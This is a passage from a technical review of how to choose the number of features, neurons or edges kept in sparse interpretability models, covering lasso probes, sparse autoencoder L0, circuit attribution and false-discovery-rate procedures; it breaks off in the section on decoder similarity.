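# Choosing how many features, neurons or edges to keep in a sparse model of a neural network, with control of errors

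## Sparse models of a network and the errors in choosing their size

A sparse model of a neural network accounts for some part of the network's behaviour with only a few of the network's pieces. Even a small language model contains more than a hundred attention heads (the components that carry information from one word of a text to another) and tens of thousands of neurons, with more connections between them than anyone could inspect by hand. Researchers who want to know how such a network does something, such as supplying the right name at the end of a sentence, therefore look for a short list of the pieces that matter. A *unit* is anything that such a list can keep or drop, such as a neuron, an attention head, a connection or an entry in a learned dictionary. The number of candidate units is p.

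Every method for choosing which units to keep has a setting that determines how many it keeps. Keeping too few leaves out units that matter, while keeping too many includes *null units*, which lack the effect or association in question. A reader of the finished explanation cannot tell these null units from the rest. Interpretability researchers mostly choose the number by habit or by eye. Statisticians faced the same problem decades ago in clinical trials and genetics, and developed procedures that limit in advance how many false selections to expect.

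### What sets the size of each model

A *probe* is a small supervised model that reads some property off a network's activations, for instance whether a text is in French. To build a sparse one, a researcher records the activations of p units on n inputs in a matrix X, puts the labels in a vector y, and fits the lasso, a form of linear regression. In the notation of Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015), in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, the lasso picks the coefficients b that minimise

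½‖y − Xb‖² + λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₚ|)

The first term is the prediction error. The second is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. A unit gets a non-zero coefficient only if the inner product between its activations and the part of y still unexplained reaches λ in absolute value, so many coefficients are exactly zero, and the units with non-zero ones form the list. A larger λ generally gives a shorter list. The same kind of penalty can be applied to the network's own weights during training by adding λ times the sum of their absolute values to the loss. The value of λ then controls how many weights stay non-zero, or how many inputs are kept if the penalty treats all the weights leaving one input as a group.

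A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, has no labels to predict. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, write its two steps as

a = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

The vector a holds the *latents*, the SAE's hidden units. The function σ sets most of them to zero, and the columns of W_dec are the dictionary directions. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λL, where L is a penalty on activity, plus an auxiliary term that revives latents that never fire. The size setting is L0, the average number of latents active on one input. In the TopK design, the researcher sets L0 directly, since only the k largest latents stay active. BatchTopK keeps the b × k largest across a batch of b inputs, so one input can use more latents than another. In designs with an L1 penalty (the lasso's)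 or a JumpReLU activation, which zeroes every value below a threshold, the researcher sets L0 indirectly through λ. If L0 is badly chosen, the latents come to mix several features.

A second choice of size comes after training, when someone who wants the latents behind one behaviour has to pick a handful from the whole dictionary. According to *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026), practitioners usually rank latents by how their activations vary with the behaviour, using correlations, differences between class means or a separate test for each latent. They then keep the latents above some cutoff.

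The remaining model is the *circuit*, which *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) defines as a set of nodes and edges in the network's computation graph. Nodes are typically attention heads or whole MLP blocks (the layers of neurons between the attention layers), and an edge carries information from one node to another. A much-studied task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right continuation is "Mary".

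To turn such a task into a circuit, a researcher pairs each prompt with a corrupted version, say one with the names swapped, and gives every edge an *attribution score*. The score is the change in the output when the value travelling along that edge comes from the corrupted prompt while the rest of the run stays clean. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) write a component's score as the output of the patched run minus the output of the clean run, averaged over prompts. Computing the scores exactly takes a separate run of the model for each edge, and even GPT-2 Small has on the order of 10,000 edges by the count in *Beyond Patching* (2026). Edge attribution patching, or EAP, uses a first-order approximation instead. It multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted activations by the gradient of the output, which scores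 every edge in a few passes. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. The researcher then sorts the edges by the absolute value of their scores, keeps the top fraction as the circuit, and overwrites all the others with their corrupted values.

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) describes a greedy variant of the last step, which starts at the output and works backwards, adding the top-ranked edges that feed the components already chosen. ACDC, an earlier algorithm, also works backwards from the output, but removes an edge if patching it changes the task metric by less than a preset threshold τ, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. All of these methods require the user to choose a fraction, a count or a threshold.

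### Why the usual choices leave false selections unlimited

Some researchers choose a sparse model's size by plotting quality against size and stopping at the elbow, where the curve flattens. For circuits, the quality measure is *faithfulness*, the share of the full model's performance that the circuit recovers. It is 0 if the circuit does no better than a model with every edge corrupted, and 1 if it matches the intact model. Another method is to set a fixed target for quality. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) defines circuit size as the smallest number of edges at which faithfulness reaches a target. It reports sizes for several targets of 85% or more because no single target is standard.

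The curve scores only the list as a whole. An edge that does nothing for the task barely changes faithfulness, so a circuit can reach 85% with any number of such edges in it. Reconstruction curves for SAEs can also favor a wrong SAE over the correct one. In an artificial setting where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso knew the true features, a trained SAE whose L0 was too low reconstructed the data better than an SAE built from the true features.

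Keeping a fixed top fraction of the edges is simpler still. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives its main faithfulness tables for circuits with 5% of the edges, and plots other sizes separately. On a graph with 10,000 edges, 5% means 500. If only 50 edges matter, at least 450 of the 500 (90%) are null. If none matter, the procedure still keeps 500, because some edges always rank highest. Mueller and colleagues avoid choosing a single size in their benchmark by cutting each ranking at ten proportions, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and averaging faithfulness over the range. This allows a fair comparison between scoring methods, but doesn't help someone choose the size of a single circuit.

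Cross-validation chooses a λ that predicts very well but tends to be too small to exclude null units. The researcher holds out part of the data, fits the lasso on the rest at each candidate λ, and keeps the λ that best predicts the held-out part. Chetverikov, Liao and Chernozhukov (2016) proved in *On Cross-Validated Lasso* that the prediction error of this method shrinks at nearly the fastest possible rate as data accumulate. But keeping a null unit with a tiny coefficient barely hurts prediction, while a λ high enough to exclude it hurts prediction more, because it also shrinks the coefficients of the relevant units.

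Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2009), in *Stability Selection*, showed the size of the effect using measurements of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium, with the rate of vitamin B2 production as the outcome. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, which cut any link between those 4,082 genes and the outcome. The cross-validated lasso kept 14 of the shuffled genes. Even if it also kept all six unshuffled genes, 14 of its 20 selections were false.

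In some problems, no choice of λ fixes this. Su and colleagues simulated an easy case: 1,000 independent variables, 1,010 observations, and 200 relevant variables with effects four times the noise. Ordinary least squares almost always ranks the 200 relevant variables above the rest. By the time the lasso had selected half of the relevant variables, it had also selected 9 null ones, and when it had selected all 200, 19% of its selections were false. Over 100 repetitions, it found on average only about 32 of the 200 before the first null variable entered. This happens because the lasso shrinks its estimate of every real effect. The shortfall stays in the unexplained part of y, where it acts as extra noise that null variables can match by chance. The accompanying theorem covers every λ, including one chosen after looking at the data, and holds even without noise, but it assumes that relevant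 variables make up a fixed fraction of the total. When relevant variables are far rarer and their effects are strong, older results predict that a suitable λ selects exactly the relevant variables, though there is no particular reason to expect cross-validation to choose that λ.

### Counting the errors

An alternative is to test every unit separately. A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the unit is null. A null unit's p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so 5% of null units have p-values below 0.05 by chance.

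Testing thousands of units at the 0.05 level can produce many false positives. The SAEs in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, mostly have 2¹⁵ = 32,768 latents. If we test each latent in one of these SAEs for a link with some behaviour, and none is relevant, about 1,638 will pass on average. This average holds even if the latents are correlated, because expectations add. If 100 latents are relevant and the test detects all of them, about 1,733 will pass, of which 94% are false positives.

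To limit such errors one first has to say which quantity to limit. Let R be the number of units selected and V the number of null units among them. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, set out most of the standard definitions:

- E[V] is the expected number of null units selected. Statisticians also call it the per-family error rate.
- The *family-wise error rate* is the probability that V is at least 1.
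- The *false discovery proportion* is V/R, or zero if R is zero. It belongs to one particular list, and nobody can observe it without knowing which units are null.
- The *false discovery rate*, or FDR, is the expected value of that proportion over repetitions of the whole experiment.
- *Power* is the share of the truly relevant units that the procedure selects.

These limits suit different purposes. An E[V] of 2 is a much bigger problem in a list of three latents than in a list of 100. Controlling the family-wise rate makes sense when a single wrong unit would invalidate the conclusion. Benjamini and Hochberg recommended the FDR for screening problems such as testing chemicals as candidate drugs, where a few false leads are tolerable but too large a share of them burdens the follow-up. Picking latents for closer study is a similar task.

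FDR control limits the average proportion of false selections because no procedure that ever selects anything can guarantee a limit on the proportion in a particular list, which is what a researcher cares about. If every unit is null, a single selection makes that proportion 100%. The FDR equals the family-wise error rate when every unit is null and never exceeds it otherwise, so any procedure that controls the family-wise error rate also controls the FDR.

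### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

The Bonferroni rule keeps a unit if its p-value is at most α/p. There are at most p null units, and each passes with probability α/p, so the expected number of false selections, E[V], is at most α. The chance of one or more false selections can't exceed E[V], so it is also at most α. This holds however the tests depend on each other. The rule loses power as p grows, because the threshold shrinks. For 32,768 latents at α = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.000003.

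The Benjamini–Hochberg rule adapts the cutoff to the data. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank i at which the i-th p-value is at most iq/p, where q is the target FDR. It then keeps the units ranked 1 through i.

Take ten units with p-values 0.001, 0.008, 0.021, 0.035, 0.06 and five above 0.2, and let q and α both be 0.1.

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg line | Bonferroni line | Kept by |
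|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | both |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | 0.01 | both |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.04 | 0.01 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 | neither |
| 6–10 | above 0.2 | 0.06 to 0.10 | 0.01 | neither |

Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four units and Bonferroni keeps two. Benjamini–Hochberg finds the largest p-value that lies below its own threshold, then keeps that unit and every unit with a smaller p-value. It would therefore have kept the third unit even if that unit's p-value had been 0.032, above its threshold, because the fourth p-value is below its threshold of 0.04.

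At a cutoff t, we expect at most p × t null units to pass, so dividing p × t by the number of units that pass gives a rough upper estimate of the false share. At t = 0.035, the estimate is 10 × 0.035 / 4 = 0.0875, which is within the target q. At t = 0.06, it is 10 × 0.06 / 5 = 0.12, which is too high. Benjamini–Hochberg takes the longest list whose estimate is at most q. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that when the tests are independent, the true FDR is at most q times the share of null units among the candidates.

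### When the tests depend on each other

Tests on the units of one network are rarely independent, since the same prompts feed all of them. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, showed that the rule keeps its guarantee under a weaker condition than independence, called *positive regression dependence on a subset*, or PRDS. A set D of outcomes is "increasing" if raising any of the test statistics never moves an outcome out of D. PRDS requires that, for every such set and each null unit, the probability that the outcome is in D never falls as that unit's own statistic rises. *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power* (2024) puts this more plainly, saying that a small p-value at a null unit must not make small p-values elsewhere less likely. One-sided tests on normally distributed statistics meet the condition if each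 null statistic has no negative correlation with any other statistic.

This is not a safe assumption for SAE latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that negative correlations are everywhere in language; for example, a text about Harry Potter is rarely French poetry. Latents for topics that rarely occur together can easily have negatively correlated test statistics.

For such cases, Benjamini and Yekutieli showed that the same rule works under any dependence if q is divided by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/p. This sum is about ln p + 0.5772, an approximation that *A more practical approach for the Benjamini-Hochberg FDR controlling procedure* (2015) recommends for very large problems. For ten units the divisor is 2.93, so the first three thresholds in the example drop to 0.0034, 0.0068 and 0.0102, and only the unit at 0.001 is kept. Bonferroni, which also limits the FDR to 0.1 under any dependence,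 keeps one more. The correction can keep more units than Bonferroni only when the list of kept units is long enough. For 32,768 latents the divisor is about 10.97, so the corrected threshold exceeds Bonferroni's from rank 11 onwards.

The correction can be needed even in the very common case of two-sided tests (which count departures in either direction) on correlated normal statistics. Most statisticians believed otherwise for about twenty years. Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, disproved this with an example that GPT-5.6 Pro, an OpenAI model, found in about 90 minutes. In the example, 96% of the units are null and move with a hidden common factor, while the relevant units move against it. At q = 0.01, the FDR exceeds 0.0104 once the number of units is large enough.

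That excess is tiny, but worse cases exist. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, showed that at q = 0.1 the worst-case FDR is at least 0.121 for two-sided tests and 0.152 for one-sided ones. Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, proved an upper limit that holds for any number of units, provided that the null statistics are jointly normal. For two-sided tests the limit is u(1 + ln(1/u)), with u = 2.718 × q. At q = 0.1 this is 0.63, and nobody yet knows where the true worst case lies between 0.121 and 0.63. Using Wei's limit to guarantee an FDR of 0.1 requires running the rule at about q = 0.0075. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction for 32,768 latents is slightly less strict, at 0.0091, and Wei's limit allows a larger q only above roughly 330,000 units.

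The worst cases require a specially arranged dependence between the null and the relevant units, and ordinary correlation probably has less effect on the average false discovery proportion. But it can make the proportion vary much more from one list to the next. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, simulated 10,000 two-sided tests, 90% of them null, at q = 0.1, for which the average false discovery proportion should be 0.09. With a typical correlation of 0.1 between tests, the average stayed within about 1% of that figure, but the standard deviation across datasets rose from about 0.011 under independence to about 0.052. A single list with a false share of 4% or 14% would not be unusual. Sun's analysis covers weak correlation in problems where the rule selects a sizeable share of the candidates, so we can infer little from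 it about a search for 20 latents among 32,768.

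## What counts as a false selection

A limit on false selections means little without a definition of a null unit. The same latent can be null under one definition and relevant under another, so a list with an FDR of 10% under one definition may contain a far larger share of nulls under another.

### Three null hypotheses

Let Xⱼ be the activation of unit j, and let y be the outcome, such as a label on each text or the log-probability that the network gives to the right answer.

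Under the *marginal* null, Xⱼ and y are independent. The usual rankings of latents by correlation or class means concern this null.

The *conditional* null holds if Xⱼ and y are independent given the activations of all the other units. Such a unit adds nothing to a prediction of y that already uses the rest. In an ordinary linear model, this means the unit's true coefficient is zero in the regression on all p units, and Su and colleagues used this definition to count the lasso's errors. Knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the units, test the conditional null.

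The *interventional* null concerns what happens when someone changes the unit. Write H for the network's activations on a prompt, F(H) for its output and Δⱼ(H) for the edit made to unit j. The null is then

E[F(H + Δⱼ(H)) − F(H)] = 0

Ablation experiments test the null hypothesis that a specified edit to a unit does not change the model's average output, so the result depends on the edit. *Ablation* replaces the unit's activation with zero or a reference value, while *steering* adds a multiple of the latent's dictionary direction. A latent that never fires on the chosen prompts is null for zero-ablation because its activation is already zero, but steering with it may change the output a great deal. A latent is also null by this definition if ablating it raises the output by 0.3 on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half, because these effects average to zero.

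Most latents that fire probably change the output a little, so their average effect is rarely exactly zero. With enough prompts, a test would reject the interventional null for nearly all of them. A researcher who wants a short list can instead call a latent null if its average effect is within a small margin of zero, say 0.001.

### What varies when the network is fixed

The network's weights and the dictionary are fixed in all of these tests. The same prompt always produces the same activations and output, so the only random element is which prompts the researcher drew. A latent's p-value therefore refers to new samples of prompts from the same source, and the latent may be null for a different source.

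The data of Guo and colleagues show how much the choice of prompts matters. They divided their prompts into *strata*, so that all prompts in a stratum had the same task, answer and length in tokens. When they pooled all the prompts of a task, the median share of a probe's coefficient that came from differences between strata was 63% to 82%, depending on the model. Most of the apparent link between a latent and the model's confidence therefore came from differences in answer and prompt length.

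A test that treats prompts as independent can give p-values that are too small if the prompts share templates. The same dataset has 1,020 prompts about capital cities, built from 51 countries and 20 templates. If a latent's effect depends mainly on the wording, the number of independent observations is closer to 20 than to 1,020.

### Two copies of one latent

Suppose that latents A and B both respond to French text. Their activations have a correlation of 0.99, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome. A marginal test at the 5% level needs only about 29 prompts to detect either one with 80% probability. A conditional test of A given B needs about 4,700 prompts for the same probability, because A adds very little to what B already explains. B alone explains 25% of the variance in the outcome, and A and B together explain 25.13%, so the correlation between A and the outcome is only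 about 0.04 once B is accounted for.

If the copies are exact, both are null in the conditional sense, since each adds nothing to the other. A procedure that controls conditional errors then correctly returns neither, even though French clearly matters. Marginal testing has the opposite fault of counting every copy as a correct selection. A list of ten copies of the French latent and one unrelated null latent has a false share of 9%, but merging the copies into one entry raises it to 50%.

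The effect of ablation depends on how the network uses the two latents, and this can't be determined from their activations. Let A and B be exact copies, equal to 1 on French text and 0 elsewhere. The three output functions below have the same value on every natural prompt, but ablation on a French prompt changes them differently.

| Output function | Change when A is ablated | Change when B is ablated | Change when both are ablated |
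|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| (A + B)/2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| the larger of A and B | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the last row both latents pass as null when a researcher ablates them one at a time, and removing both destroys the behaviour.

### Backups in circuits

Real networks have cases much like the last row. In GPT-2 Small's circuit for the "Mary and John" sentences, a few attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. If a researcher ablates them, other heads that had been largely inactive take over. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, compare this to a puzzle from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle.

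The usual score for a set of components is the performance lost when they take their values from the corrupted prompt. Components downstream can compensate for this change, so a modified score also fixes some of them, called *witnesses*, at their clean values. Adding witnesses raised the score of the primary name mover heads from 0.14 to 1.16 and lowered that of the backups from 0.74 to 0.60. A researcher who kept only units with a large effect on their own would have kept the backups and might have dropped the primary heads, which normally perform the task.

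Nobody knows in advance which components to fix, and there are too many combinations to test them all. Even the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small form 10,296 pairs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore built JuntaLearner, a method that learns which sets are worth testing. It gives each head a score that determines how often the head appears in random sets. It patches each set, measures the loss in performance and raises the scores of heads in damaging sets. The sets start large, to reveal heads that matter only in combination, and shrink during training.

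The gains over scoring heads one at a time were small. Across fifteen combinations of three models and five tasks, the method with one fixed configuration per model scored 0.65 for the performance lost when the circuit is patched, against 0.64 for exact single-head patching. The two tied at 0.59 on faithfulness. Choosing the best configuration separately for each task and measure raised the figures to 0.67 and 0.61, but this overstates the gain because the configurations were chosen using the same scores. Fixing all available witnesses lowered every measure on GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B it made the circuits more specific to their task but worsened the other two measures. Backups can reverse a ranking, as they do for the GPT-2 name movers, but that example does not establish that this happens in most circuits.

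A head has several interventional nulls, depending on whether the other heads are intact, fixed, or patched along with it. JuntaLearner ranks heads but does not limit false selections under any of these nulls. Adding a limit would also require choosing the right null value for the score. A simpler version of the method scores a head by the average effect of sets that contain it minus the average effect of equally large sets that don't. A head that does nothing has an expected score below zero, because it takes a place that a useful head could have filled. If there are ten heads whose effects simply add up and one does nothing, its expected score is minus one ninth of the total effect of the others, so comparing its score with zero would test the wrong null.

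### Marginal tests where nobody intervenes

In some applications the marginal null is the right one. Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, uses SAE latents to study what people write about in open-ended surveys and experiments. Each text becomes a list of zeros and ones recording which latents fired on at least one of its tokens. In a randomised experiment, the null for a latent is that the treatment doesn't change its probability of firing. The latent's effect inside the language model doesn't matter here, because nobody plans to steer the model.

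There are usually far fewer texts than latents, and the latents' tests depend on each other in unknown ways. Carlson handles this with a bootstrap that estimates the dependence from the data. Each repetition multiplies each text's deviations from the mean by a random normal number, sums the results over texts for each latent, and records the k-th largest sum. The first cutoff is the 95th percentile of these recorded sums over many repetitions. Later steps can lower the cutoff for the remaining latents. In large samples, the probability of k or more false selections is at most 5%, provided k is small. When k = 1, this probability is the family-wise error rate.

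In one application, with 12,005 latents and 1,033 survey texts, the procedure selected 2 latents at k = 1 and 11 at k = 5. At k = 5, we can be 95% confident that at most four of the 11 selections (36%) are false. Several of the 11 were overlapping "article" latents, so there were fewer than 11 distinct findings.

The same procedure can limit, with high probability, the proportion of false selections in a particular list. This is a stronger guarantee than a limit on the average proportion over repetitions. With k = 5, up to four selections may be false, so a researcher needs at least 40 selections to be 95% sure that no more than 10% of the list is false. With 11 selections, this version returns an empty list. With k = 1, it keeps the original two.

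### Why association does not determine the effect of an edit

Most interpretability researchers who pick latents plan to use them to edit the network, and the marginal null can mislead for that purpose. Guo and colleagues first proved that scores computed from activations and outputs on natural prompts generally can't determine what an edit will do.

Take the activations x₁, x₂, … on the observed prompts, and let V be the space spanned by the differences between them. Choose a direction ζ at right angles to V and define a second output function

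F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζᵀ(x − x₁)

The added term is zero on every observed prompt, so F and F_ζ produce identical data, and every correlation, rank test and probe coefficient is the same for both. But if an edit moves the activations by ū on average, its average effects under F_ζ and F differ by ūᵀζ. If ū lies partly outside V, ζ can be chosen to make the average effect under F_ζ any number, positive or negative. The first two rows of the table of copies are an example. A and B always move together on natural prompts, so their activations lie on a line, and ablating one of them moves the activations off that line.

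In the experiments, the argument applied to nearly all of each steering edit, because a median of 99.9% of the edit's length lay outside V. Small samples are a large part of the reason. A stratum had at most eleven prompts, so V had at most ten dimensions, while the activation at a single position has 768 in GPT-2 and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. If natural prompts in general move the activations in every direction, V would cover every direction given enough data, but an association would still be a poor predictor of an edit's effect.

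To show why, the second result compares two predictions of an edit's effect. The *attribution* multiplies the edit by the output's gradient, as edge attribution patching does:

α = E[Δ(H)ᵀ∇F(H)]

The other prediction, ρ, comes from a linear probe fitted across prompts. It multiplies the probe's coefficient by the average change that the edit makes to whatever the probe reads. The difference between the two splits exactly into three terms:

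ρ − α = s + c − e

s = wᵀ(cov(H, y) − Σγ)

c = (Σw − ū)ᵀγ

e = E[(Δ(H) − ū)ᵀ(∇F(H) − γ)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and γ is the average gradient. The vector w is the direction the probe reads, scaled so that Σw is the change in activations we normally see when the probe's reading changes by the size of the edit.

The term s, the Stein residual, is the error from using a slope fitted across prompts in place of the network's average local slope. It is zero if the output is a linear function of the activations or if the activations are normally distributed. The omitted-variable term c arises because a latent's activation is correlated with many other activations. The probe's estimate for the latent includes the effects of all of them, but the edit changes only the latent. The last term, e, is the covariance between the size of the edit and the network's sensitivity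 to it. It is zero for steering, which makes the same edit on every prompt, but can be nonzero for ablation, which makes a large edit where the latent is strongly active and none where it is inactive.

Guo and colleagues give a small example of each. The last column adds the actual average change in the output, computed from the same functions.

| Activation | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction ρ | Attribution α | Source of the gap | Actual change |
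|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally likely | x³ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | s = −2 | 4 |
| two copies of X | second copy | add 1 to the first copy | 1 | 0 | c = 1 | 0 |
| 0 or 2, equally likely | x²/4 | set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | e = −0.5 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the probe's estimate is exactly right and the gradient's is twice the true effect. Ablation moves the activation from 2 to 0, which is a value in the data used to fit the probe, but the gradient at 2 is steeper than the average slope between 2 and 0. Attribution describes the effects of small edits, and it too is an approximation for large ones.

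### How large the gap is in practice

The experiments used four models, each with an SAE at one layer: GPT-2 with 24,576 latents, Gemma-2-2B with 16,384, Gemma-2-9B with 131,072 and Llama-3.1-8B with 32,768. Eleven tasks covered facts, words, patterns in the prompt and arithmetic. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer, measured in standard deviations within each task. Guo and colleagues scored the latents on 7,063 prompts with FDFI, a measure of importance that accounts for correlations between latents, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg rule at q = 0.05. They measured the effects of edits on 1,755 other prompts.

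For the latents selected in this way, the probe's coefficient typically overstated the attribution of a steering edit by a factor of about 22 to 36. For latents chosen because their coefficients were largest, the coefficients were about 130 to 400 times the measured effect of a small steering step. Noise in the coefficients can't explain the whole gap. In 20,000 simulations for each model where noise was the only difference, the typical ratio of attribution to coefficient was always higher than the observed one.

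Attribution matched the effect of small steering steps almost perfectly, as expected, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small step. Ablating single latents is a more demanding test. Among ablations that changed the output, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe did so in 17% to 35%.

The probe's figures look worse than chance because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. The probe read only the final position of the prompt, and many latents fire only earlier, so it often predicted no change. Probes that averaged over all positions mostly fixed this problem, but they still gave the wrong sign in 16% to 54% of cases and overstated the effects. The gradient's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 or more with the actual effects of ablation on GPT-2 and Llama, but only about 0.6 on the two Gemma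 models.

### Steering with a list chosen for association

Controlling the FDR for association does not limit the share of selected latents that do nothing when someone steers or ablates them. In the data of Guo and colleagues, 208 of the 756 latent-task pairs they could evaluate had an ablation attribution of at most 0.001 standard deviations. If we call those null, 28% of the selections were false for the purpose of ablation, although the list had a 5% FDR target for association. The figure is rough because the threshold is arbitrary and some of these averages may hide effects that cancel across prompts.

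The latent with the strongest association also need not have the largest effect when ablated. On the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the top-ranked of 39 selected latents raised it to 0.353, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. This example was selected by a rule that required attribution to do better, so it can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

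A fairer comparison was to ablate whole sets of up to ten latents on held-out prompts. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in all 28 combinations of model and task. They had larger effects than sets from the FDFI list in 23 of the 28, but smaller effects on average on Gemma-2-2B, and the interval for the overall difference included zero. A good observational list can therefore contain latents that affect the model's output, even though its error rate doesn't guarantee this.

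These results carry over less well to practical steering when the edit is large. When the steering step equalled a latent's largest observed activation, the attribution was off by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of the selected latents. At five times that step, it was off by that much for 65% to 74% of them. The study also covers one layer per model, and only 23 of the evaluated pairs come from Llama.

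A researcher who wants an error rate for steering can use association to choose candidate latents, steer with each one on new prompts at the intended strength, and apply the multiple-testing rule to those results. The prompts need to be new because the candidates look good partly by luck on the prompts used to choose them. With 50 candidates, the Bonferroni threshold is about 650 times as high as for a dictionary of 32,768 latents. However, this method misses any latent that has a real effect but no visible association.

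## How many latents should be active in a sparse autoencoder

Every test described so far takes the SAE's dictionary as given. If a latent's direction mixes several features, a test can correctly show that the latent affects the output without showing which feature is responsible. The amount of mixing depends heavily on L0, the average number of latents active per input, so a researcher has to choose L0 before testing or selecting latents.

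### Setting L0, and why reconstruction error cannot choose it

The researcher sets L0 directly in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, and in BatchTopK it can be a fraction such as 1.8. After training, BatchTopK replaces the batch rule with a single activation threshold shared by all latents, so that a latent's activity no longer depends on the other texts in the batch. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. With JumpReLU or an L1 penalty, the researcher has to find a suitable λ by trial, training a new SAE whenever L0 is too high or too low. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoided the repeated runs with a controller that adjusts λ during training until L0 reaches a target.

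In all four designs, someone still has to choose how many latents should be active. A plot of reconstruction error against L0 has no minimum to pick, because the error generally falls as more latents fire. Researchers also use such plots to compare designs at the same L0, assuming that the dictionary with the lower error is better. *Sparse but Wrong*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, uses artificial data to show how this assumption fails.

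### Toy models with known features

Their smallest model has five features, each a direction at right angles to the others in a 20-dimensional space. Each feature is active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for features 1 to 4 each acquired a component of feature 0. When the correlation was −0.4, that component was negative.

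A larger model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. An SAE trained at that L0 again recovered the features. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. At 18, some latents were mixtures, but many were still correct. On 100,000 fresh samples, the SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features and held to the same L0.

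An example with two features shows why a wrong dictionary can have a lower error than the correct one. Suppose that feature 1 fires alone on 40% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 40%, always with strength 1, and that only one latent may fire at a time. If the two latents match the two features exactly, the SAE misses one feature whenever both are present, and the average squared error is 0.4. If the first latent instead mixes features 1 and 2 in the proportions 0.6 to 0.4, the error falls to 0.154. A dictionary with one latent for feature 1 and another for the sum of both features would have zero error, although it has no latent for feature 2.

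Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved a general version for TopK SAEs with features at right angles and no bias terms. Let A be the event that latent i fires while feature j is present but latent j is left out, and let mᵢ and mⱼ be the strengths of the two features. If latent i tilts towards feature j by a small amount ε, the error at first changes at the rate

−2 P(A) E[mᵢmⱼ | A]

This is negative whenever A can happen. The tilt also adds error on inputs where feature j is absent or latent j fires, but that error is proportional to ε², so it is negligible for a small enough tilt. The correct dictionary is therefore not a local minimum, and training will move away from it.

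The condition holds whenever some inputs have more than k active features. In a plain TopK SAE, this usually happens even when k equals the true average number of active features, because that number varies between inputs. BatchTopK, which the experiments used, can give more latents to inputs with many active features. The theorem also implies mixing between uncorrelated features that sometimes occur together, but the experiments found no mixing when the correlation was zero. This difference may be due to the trained SAEs' biases, which can absorb the average of what the latents miss.

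Setting L0 too low also does more lasting damage than setting it too high. When the researchers lowered L0 gradually from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE ended up with the correct features, but when they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents were still wrong at the end.

*SynthSAEBench* extends the comparison to 16,384 artificial features with hierarchies and correlations, of which 34 are active on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45. Matryoshka SAEs, whose first few latents must also reconstruct the input on their own, had the latents that best matched the true features, but they reconstructed the input poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick their latents one after another, reconstructed the input better without learning the true features.

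### Decoder similarity

The researcher cannot compare latents with the true features of a real network, because nobody has a list of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead compare the latents with each other. If many latents have absorbed a component of the same feature, their directions will be more alike than they should be. Write wᵢ for the dictionary direction of latent i and p for the number of latents. The *decoder similarity* is the average absolute cosine over all pairs:

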